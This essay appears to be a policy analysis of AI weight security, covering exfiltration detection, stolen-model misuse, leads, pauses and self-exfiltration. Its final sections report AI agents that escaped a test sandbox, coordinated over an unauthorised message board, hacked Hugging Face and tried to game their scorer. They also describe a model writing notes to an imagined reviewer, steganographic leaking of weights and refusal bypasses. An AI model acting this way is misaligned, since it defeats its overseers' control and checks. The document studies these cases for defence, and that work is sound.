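An attacker who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to customers, and may need no other channel to get them out. Filters for strange text would probably miss this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect it, called inference verification (inference means running a trained model).

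The method exploits the way a language model picks its words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. The randomness is artificial: the computer generates it from a starting number called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and the same seed should therefore give almost exactly the same answer every time. Someone who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and another run can reveal the changes. The check has three steps:

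1. The gateway that passes answers to customers logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate server with a trusted copy of the model re-runs a random sample and works out how likely the model was to choose each token.
3. The security team investigates answers with too many tokens that the model should not have chosen.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it. A model generates an answer one token at a time, but it can process a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. The company also has to check only a sample of answers, provided the attacker can't predict which ones.

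Two runs still differ slightly even without tampering. Chips round numbers, and the order in which they add them varies with their workload, which occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible choice for about 2% of tokens. A thief can hide data in those choices without looking suspicious, so the method can limit the size of the leak but not eliminate it.

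Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). On the largest, less than 0.5% of the output could carry hidden data, and the method wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of tokens. A thief who wanted to stay unnoticed would need at least 200 times as long, which in their example raises the time to steal a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. They calculated the most data that any technique could hide, so the result doesn't depend on guessing which one the thief would use.

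The system works only if the checking server and the logs are out of the attacker's reach, every answer matches a real prompt, and there is no other way out. The attacker might also find prompts that produce many more close calls than the ordinary conversations in the test, and the experiments left out a common technique for speeding up large models. The 200-day estimate is for uncompressed weights. If the thief can make them 16 times smaller, the time falls to about 12 days, and at 100 times smaller, to two. The system only detects a leak unless the company holds back answers until they pass the check, and Rinberg and colleagues say it can't protect weights by itself.

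Even if all these assumptions held, the check would miss one kind of leak. It compares an answer with what the model would normally produce, so if the model itself leaked its weights as part of its normal behaviour, the trusted copy would give the same answer and the check would not flag it.

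## If alignment is easy: stolen weights and misuse

If alignment turns out to be easy, most of the remaining danger comes from the people who use a model, so the main question is who holds its weights. A developer can refuse to let its model plan a break-in at a hospital. Someone who steals the weights can choose to allow it, and a well-aligned model will then plan the break-in competently.

"Aligned" could also mean that the model has decent values of its own and would refuse to work for a criminal. That would help only if the thief couldn't remove the refusals, and at present a thief usually could.

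### What a thief leaves behind

Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. The developer also can't correct its mistakes on a stolen copy, whereas it can normally fix a flaw in its filters for every customer at once, or withdraw a model that proves too dangerous. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, points out that such measures require control over access to the model. The paper is about open-weight models, which anyone can download, but developers don't control access to stolen copies either.

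Stolen weights retain the model's refusal training, but that training is shallow. A model picks up dangerous knowledge during its early training on huge amounts of text, and later training teaches it to decline certain requests without removing that knowledge. According to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people who work on policy, anyone can already download copies of open models with the refusals removed. Private models have the same hidden abilities. The models Anthropic sells to the public could build working attacks on software when the company switched off their safeguards.

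A thief often wouldn't need to retrain a stolen model to get past its refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a few requests from AISI's testers, they got past the refusals by asking again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple techniques for bypassing the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Their analysis for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reports that these techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but someone who stole Claude's weights would be running the model without any separate filters.

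### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are a thin layer over knowledge the model still has, a developer could try to keep the model from learning that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the full text for one model and text without material related to biological weapons for others.

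The filter flagged any document containing two or more words on a list drawn from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small language model in the last phase of training to identify and keep the harmless ones, which roughly halved the amount removed in that phase. Because the word search cleared more than nine documents in ten, the whole process added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

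On a test of specialist knowledge that kept the models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining, but filtering remained effective for 10,000. Circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

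This is the best result of its kind so far, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two specialised chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. A state that had stolen a frontier model could use far more computing power and text. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge of facts that stand in for dangerous ones, not whether a model could help anyone build a weapon.

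The protection failed when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking fixed this, but no defence they tried held up when they combined the passages with retraining. They note that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is reassuring when one document holds the answer, but less so when the answer has to be pieced together from many, which a capable model is good at doing.

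Stein-Perlman tentatively counted unlearning among the few methods that still help after a theft. These experiments suggest that keeping a model from learning something helps more than trying to remove the knowledge later. Filtering training data also seems poorly suited to preventing hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing the program, so a developer that filtered out that understanding would probably ruin the model for its best-paying customers.

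### Claude Mythos Preview

For hacking, the developer's remaining safeguard is to control who can use the model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic instead gave access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in important software first. This kind of restriction fails if someone steals the weights. A thief who copied them in April would have had the model at about the same time as the approved defenders, and no one would have monitored how the thief used it.

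A thief who stole Mythos Preview's weights would probably have gained a model ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into a single index, which puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Most of the tests measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, rather than finding flaws in software. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a step up, especially on simulated attacks with many stages.

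The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its main advantages in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and more accurately identifies which flaws are serious.

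The ability to develop exploits is enough to make a stolen model dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks use publicly known flaws that the victim hasn't yet fixed. Anthropic gave 21 recent security fixes for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview, which worked out eight complete attacks from them. The slowest took less than six hours to develop.

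### If anyone can download something as good

The marginal-risk objection is that, even if all of this is true, preventing theft only delays misuse if an equally capable model will soon be free to download. Uren (2026) takes roughly this view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in the security newsletter Risky Business. The newsletter describes an attacker who gave Claude vague, unskilled instructions and let it research targets, write the attack code and collect the data. The models involved were no longer at the frontier, and a free model running on the attacker's own machine could now do the same.

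The size of the gap between open-weight and private models therefore matters a good deal. The latest general measurement is from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a private model on public sale first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears.

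The gap between open-weight and private models is wider in hacking. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best private models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The two estimates come from different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap is growing again. The choice of test also affects estimates of the overall gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests that keep their questions private.

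For a thief, all these figures are probably too low. They count from a model's public release, but a thief could steal a model that its developer hasn't released, such as Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote at the end of September, nearly six months after Mythos Preview was announced, that models with similar abilities had arrived. Even six months may understate how far GLM-5.3 lags. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

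The made-up numbers used earlier for the value of protection can show whether such gaps are long enough to matter. In the easy case, protection broke even if about 38% of the harm from a theft would not have happened anyway. Suppose a stolen model does harm at a steady rate for a year, and the theft stops making a difference on the day an equal open model comes out. The share is then the gap in months divided by 12, and protection breaks even at a gap of four and a half months:

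| Gap | Share of harm not arriving otherwise (r) | Result after all costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | −1 |
| 4.5 months | 0.375 | 0 |
| 6.5 months | 0.54 | 1.3 |

On these numbers, the general gap is too short to justify the cost, but the gap in hacking is long enough. The weakest assumption is that harm occurs at a steady rate. New kinds of attack do the most damage before defenders adapt, and if half of the year's harm came in the first three months, even a three-month gap would be worth protecting.

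The calculation also treats theft as a single event, but developers release new models every few months, and a thief with lasting access could copy each one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, estimates that open models trail the best private models by about 4.4 months, and that the private models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If alignment is easy, security that holds denies thieves that extra ability for as long as the gap lasts.

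### Using the months

A delay is more useful if defenders take advantage of it. According to Fasano and colleagues, the companies in Project Glasswing used theirs to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, because somebody has to write each fix and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Companies often test fixes first, in case one crashes their systems, and many fixes require taking a service offline.

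Publishing a security fix can increase the risk to users who are slow to install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its research, includes a test of this from October 2026. The makers of Firefox publish changes to its code before the update reaches users, and GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from that interval into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Defenders would therefore benefit from using part of any delay to get fixes to users faster, as well as to find more flaws. But not all defenders can move faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the critic Papadatos, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

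Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders who are not on the access list. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the safeguards on leading American models had blocked Hugging Face's requests for help. This is part of the case for open release, but it is a weaker argument for tolerating theft, since a thief has no reason to share a copy with the victims of an attack.

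All of these measurements concern software, and AISI warns against applying its own to other abilities. A few months may be worth less in biology, where defenders can't send out a patch and would rarely have time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Keeping a dangerous model private would still postpone the harm, but the world might be little better prepared when an open model caught up.

### Criminals and states

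A criminal group that steals a model can use it, publish it or sell access to it in an existing market. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy with its own brokers, payment services and weapons markets. No single task is the main bottleneck in this economy, so AI agents that help a little with many tasks could change it greatly, and agents running on private machines can do this without a company monitoring them. But Saxe thinks free models are already good enough for this.

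Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most criminals therefore have little reason to attempt a difficult theft for a somewhat better tool that is expensive to run. The greater danger is that a group that did succeed might publish the weights out of spite, for fame or after a failed ransom demand. Everyone would then have access to a model that its developer never prepared for open release, and nobody could recall the copies.

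A state would more likely keep its copy secret, and its gain would depend on what it already has. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems, so China would gain only what the stolen model does better than those. That advantage may not matter much for repression. Sorting through a population's messages to find dissidents takes an obedient model and a lot of computing power, and existing open models can probably do a good part of the work already. A stolen model might do it better, without the reluctance some human officials would feel.

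Espionage and war are different because the advantage there depends on being ahead of the other side. An intelligence service with a model like Mythos Preview could spend a few months breaking into foreign networks before their owners had fixed the flaws, and it could keep that access after open models caught up with the stolen one. Once spies have hidden themselves in a power company's systems, fixing the flaw they came in by doesn't remove them. The calculation above assumes that the theft stops mattering when open models catch up, so it understates the harm from a state that makes good use of its lead.

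SL3 should stop most criminals, who are the thieves most likely to publish the weights. Stopping the most capable states takes SL4 or SL5, which require much more effort. If alignment is easy, the main benefit of that extra effort is denying a few rival governments a temporary advantage. Whether this is worth it depends on how far ahead the model is. It probably isn't if open models will catch up in three months, but it could be if the model is as large a jump as Mythos Preview in an ability that states can immediately use against each other.

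## If alignment is hard: theft, shrinking leads and reckless deployment

If alignment is hard, a developer with a very capable new model needs time before trusting it with anything important. Its researchers have to find out how the model behaves when nobody is checking, and may have to train a different one. A company that is ahead can use its lead to do this work before a rival overtakes it. Joe Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay from March 2026, and points out that the size of the lead limits how much time the company has.

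A theft can end the leader's time for safety work in a day. A rival that copies the weights of the leader's best model has caught up, however poor its own models were. The leader can then cut its safety work short and go back to making its models more capable, or it can continue that work and let the thief overtake it. Carlsmith calls the second option "dropping out of the race". It has limited value, because the companies still racing pose the danger that the careful one wanted to avoid.

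The thief has a model that its own developer didn't yet trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves don't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give AI companies a reason to deploy models safely. They may also know less about the model than its developer does, because weight files don't record which tests the model cheated on or which jobs its developer stopped giving it. A thief who also took the safety team's reports would know about these problems and could use the model more safely.

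A government that stole a model might handle it carefully, since governments don't want to lose control of their own systems either. But Carlsmith warns that some actors may not believe in alignment risk, and would rush ahead whatever anyone else did. If one of them gets the weights, the leading developer's caution no longer protects anyone from that model.

Theft could also weaken the safety promises that AI companies make. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's safety policy, objects that the company now commits to caution only while it is in the lead. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. That worry is reasonable, but under such a policy a careless rival could release Anthropic from its commitment by stealing its best model.

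### How much of a lead a developer can spend

A developer can't use its whole lead for safety work. It doesn't know exactly how far behind its rivals are, and it needs time to get back to full speed, so it has to keep some distance in hand:

spendable lead = lead − safety margin

A developer with a nine-month lead and a two-month margin can spend seven months. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative.

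Suppose that thieves succeed 0.5 times a year on average, that a single theft at any point in the nine months erases the lead, and that safety work cut short is worth nothing. The chance of no theft in nine months is e^(−0.5 × 0.75), or about 69%, so the expected spendable lead is 69% of seven months, or about 4.8 months. If the developer instead has protection with an 85% chance of holding for two years, the chance of it holding for nine months is 0.85^(9/24), or about 94%, and the expected spendable lead rises to about 6.6 months.

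The gain of 1.8 months depends heavily on the length of the lead:

| Lead | Spendable lead | Expected, with 0.5 thefts a year | Expected, with the better protection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 0.9 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 9 months | 7 months | 4.8 months | 6.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 24 months | 22 months | 8.1 months | 18.7 months | 10.6 months |

A developer with a two-year lead has much more to protect than one that is barely ahead, and thieves have more time to steal its weights. Weight security is therefore worth most when combined with something else that makes the lead long.

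The assumption that unfinished work is worthless suits a project whose result comes at the end, such as a new training method, but testing a model produces something useful every week. If every month before a theft counts, the nine-month lead gives an expected 6.1 months of useful work without the protection and 6.8 with it, so the gain shrinks to about three weeks.

Nobody knows the real rate of theft either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but the best operations rarely become public. The 85% is just as uncertain, because RAND's experts disagreed widely about defences against the strongest states. The calculation also assumes that the developer finds out about the theft. If it doesn't, it will keep slowing down because it believes it is still ahead.

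*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much time they allow for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. The seven months in the example fall within Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes as making good use of limited resources without ensuring a high degree of safety. If alignment needs years, a company in this position would have far too little time even with perfect security.

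### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a theft cutting into a lead is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence officers think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one, which OpenBrain may by then protect too well.

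In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies wait until February 2027, then steal the model Agent-2 with help from inside OpenBrain, the company that developed it. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the theft too late to stop it. The US government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and retaliates with cyberattacks, which do no serious damage to the Chinese AI company DeepCent. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

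The theft matters most in September, when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. If OpenBrain wanted to stay at least two months ahead, a six-month lead would have given it four months to investigate, but its two-month lead gives it no time.

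The scenario can't show that any of this is likely, since how far DeepCent trails is an assumption. The stolen weights help keep DeepCent close, but so do the algorithmic secrets and the design of the next model that its spies send home. Still, the choice facing China's leaders reveals a problem with the constant rate of theft used in the calculation above. An attacker who expects only one good chance has a reason to save it for the most valuable model. Years without a theft would then be poor evidence that the protection works, and the attack would tend to come when the developer most needed its lead.

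### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic gave up a little of its lead in this way in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies now need to slow down, though he calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic therefore delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the main reasons are to improve the security guarding the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Improving security before pretraining makes sense because the model has no weights to steal until training starts.

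Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a lead of 6 to 12 months over its Chinese rivals could give up four to ten months and still be two months ahead, so six weeks is well within its limit. But if an American rival is three months behind, the company can give up only one month to keep that two-month margin, and six weeks is too long.

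A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. An ordinary training schedule wouldn't explain why the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Nor would it explain why Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

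The AI Futures Project replied the next day with *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown will probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, American companies would resume and go as slowly as they could without losing to China.

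In the group's model, Anthropic's delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei has also proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model is allowed to help develop the next one. In the group's model, that would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

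The two-to-three-day figure measures lost progress in capabilities and leaves out any improvement in security. In the nine-month example, better protection was worth 1.8 months, slightly more than a delay of six weeks. The example shows that a delay can gain more time than it uses, but it doesn't prove that the six weeks were justified, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much safer the weights will be in January. Lifland's larger objection still stands, because a company that needs years can't get them from a lead of months, however well it guards the lead.

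The gaps that Amodei describes also limit how much time security gives the leading company. Its nearest rivals are other American companies, which can catch up by training their own models, so keeping out foreign spies doesn't delay them. Security would give extra time if every American company had to slow down together, because the lead that mattered would then be America's lead over China. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about using domestic regulation for this, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American development would also leave China with worse models and algorithms to steal. But a thief who took the best American model could build on it while American companies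 waited, so a national slowdown depends on the security of every company with a model worth stealing.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that one company could start alone. The company would stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others don't follow. This limits what the company loses by being the only one to stop, provided nobody steals the paused model. If a rival does, the company may have no lead left when it resumes training.

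### Agreements that depend on knowing where the weights are

An agreement between countries could provide years instead of months, but it would create new requirements for weight security. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI. Verification is central to the plan because the two sides don't trust each other.

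Large training runs need huge numbers of chips, which inspectors can look for. Checking how a country uses a model it already has is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that monitoring inference requires that the monitors know about every running copy and that every copy has the agreed oversight. A single copy on a hidden server would violate both conditions. They think the most promising approach is to confine the weights to one data centre, or a few, and watch those closely. They estimate that this approach would take one to five years to develop.

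They consider other ways of finding every copy, all with serious weaknesses:

- A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them, but the chips may not be secure enough.
- One layer of the model could run only in a monitored centre, so that no copy works without it. This fails if someone can reconstruct the layer.
- An international authority could control what nearly all the world's AI chips are allowed to run, if it could be sure of covering them all.

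Confining weights under an agreement is harder than ordinary security because the owner may want to move them. A government could sign the agreement and then secretly send a copy to a military site. The protection has to hold against the people who run the data centre and the government behind them, and the other side has to be able to check that it does. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the tamper-proof modules described earlier, which never release the weights they hold, could be a basis for such commitments.

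Inspections create a risk of theft. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American-Chinese slowdown, both countries move almost all their AI chips to licensed data centres. *Introducing Plan A* explains that each side's auditors could inspect the other's centres, using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A country is unlikely to let a rival's auditors into the buildings where its best models run unless it is confident the auditors can't leave with a copy of the weights.

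Secure weights also make cheating less rewarding. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects. This assumes the secret project has to develop its own models. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than developing one, so a stolen copy could make a small hidden cluster dangerous.

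### A thief with too few chips

A stolen model is useless without chips to run it on. Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI, and considers American export controls very successful at limiting China's supply. *AI 2027* forecast that China would have about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. In its scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain alone has twice as much as China by August 2027. These forecasts, made in 2025, suggest how short of chips a Chinese thief could be.

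The shortage matters most if the thief wants to use the model for AI research, which takes many copies of the model and a large number of experiments. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent runs the stolen Agent-2 but advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of computing power. A slow thief lets the leader rebuild its lead. If the two are level on the day of the theft, the thief advances at a fraction k of the leader's speed, and the leader works at full speed for t months, then:

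new lead in months = t × (1/k − 1)

The lead is the time the thief would need to reach the point where the leader has stopped. The leader needs nine months to regain a nine-month lead if the thief moves at half the leader's speed, and three months if the thief moves at a quarter of it.

The objection is therefore strong if the thief is very short of chips. But Chinese developers have stayed within 6 to 12 months of the Americans despite the shortage, which means they have advanced at roughly the same pace. Anthropic attributes this to talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. They may not keep up if progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI researchers. To build a new lead, the leader also has to spend months making AI more capable instead of safer, and then do the postponed safety work on a stronger model, which could be harder to align.

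A shortage of chips does less to prevent reckless use. It limits how many copies a thief can run, but even a few copies of a model that its own developer can't control might do serious damage inside a government's networks. A state short of chips could also give the stolen model priority over other uses. The shortage could even encourage recklessness, because testing and monitoring take up chips that the thief would rather use to catch up.

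### If nobody can solve alignment

If alignment is so hard that no amount of extra time leads to a solution, protecting weights seems only to postpone the outcome, because another developer will eventually train an equally dangerous model.

Whether postponement is worth it depends on what people lose by waiting. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the risk of some other existential catastrophe might be about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A reduction of that size should be easy to achieve if alignment research is making any real progress.

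If research makes no progress, waiting fails this test. But if alignment is impossible, the test no longer applies, because there is no safe superintelligence to wait for. People would give up only the benefits of dangerous systems, and could keep the benefits of weaker ones they can control. Each year of delay would give everyone another year of life before a catastrophe, and would be another year in which governments might agree not to build the dangerous systems.

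In that case nothing except such an agreement would prevent the catastrophe, and weight security would matter mainly as a support for it. The earlier made-up example shows how much the value of protection depends on an agreement. In the hard case, that value was −0.4 when 40% of the harm from a theft would not have happened without the theft. If an agreement stops other countries from training their own dangerous models, a stolen copy becomes the main way to get one, and that share might rise to 60%. With the same costs and side-harms, the value is then 4.4. If there is no agreement and rivals are close to building the same thing, the share might be 20% and the value −5.2, although the formula gives no credit for delaying harm.

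The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Carlsmith also doubts that countries could keep up a halt for decades, because so many actors might eventually build AI unsafely and a change of government could end a country's support. Still, any agreement would need secure weights from the start. If the protection took five years to develop, governments that began work only after signing would have it five years late.

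## When the model itself might take the weights

If alignment is of intermediate difficulty, developers will have useful models that they can't fully trust. They will probably still use them to write code, run experiments and maintain computers, sometimes on the same networks that hold the weights. A model with aims of its own might then try to copy its weights to machines its developer doesn't control, which is called self-exfiltration.

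A language model has little advantage over a human thief in stealing its own weights. It can't read them by introspection, and an agent (a model that takes actions by itself, using software) usually acts through a different computer from the chips that run it. Like a human thief, the model would have to break into the machines that store the weights, send a very large file past the developer's defences and find enough specialised chips to run the copy.

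### Why an escaped copy is hard to correct

A developer that holds every copy of a model can retrain it, go back to an earlier version or switch it off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February, after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic could do this because it controlled which version people would run.

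Switching a model off can be slow even for a developer that holds all the copies. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found evidence that its models had attacked another company during a test. According to its technical report, OpenAI had shut down the family of research models mainly responsible and locked down their weights by 23 July, but it then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. All of these models were on computers OpenAI controlled. To stop a copy on someone else's computers, OpenAI would have to find those computers and then persuade or force their owner to act, and by then the copy might have copied itself again.

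Laws that rely on the developer have the same weakness. The news article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. A developer couldn't carry out that order on a copy that had escaped.

An escaped copy would still need a cluster of expensive chips, and the cluster's owner might notice the misuse. A state that stole the same model and had its own data centres would not have these problems. The copy would be much harder to stop if it found a way to pay for computing power, or if a government or criminal group chose to run it.

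### Defences that work against spies and models

Many defences against theft depend on the size of the file or the route it takes, so they work the same way whether the thief is a person or the model itself. A cap on outgoing data slows a model as much as it slows a spy, and isolation removes the connection that either would use. If two people have to approve any operation on the weights, a model that has taken over one employee's account still can't copy them by itself.

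Thiergart and colleagues mention misaligned models only briefly in their draft SL5 standard. They call such models "a distinct form of insider threat" that might sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves, and say the defences against them overlap substantially with those against states. They add no defences specific to misaligned models in the first version, but expect later versions to do more.

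This overlap strengthens the argument for weight security in the intermediate case, because the same protection lowers the chance of both kinds of theft. The two can also combine. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant hostile text in outside data, and that a model which reads it might help move the protected weights. They want developers to quarantine all outside data until they have screened it, but admit that no current screening is good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker. Through such an attack, a foreign intelligence service might get help from inside the company without recruiting any of its staff.

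Protections that rely on judging people work less well against a model. A company can check an applicant's past and references, and most employees are afraid of prison, but neither helps with a model. Dishonest employees are also usually few, whereas every copy of a model has the same faults.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The companies were running the models without some of the safeguards in customers' versions, to measure the models' full abilities.

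OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the more serious case, which began in a test called ExploitGym. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents taking the test had no direct internet access, but they found previously unknown flaws in the software around them, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

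*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found when OpenAI asked them to examine the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had helped each other through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it; the agents weren't trying to escape. They had already found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, and OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the effort was pointless.

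OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Some of its staff saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June its security responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, and found evidence of its own models' involvement only on 20 July.

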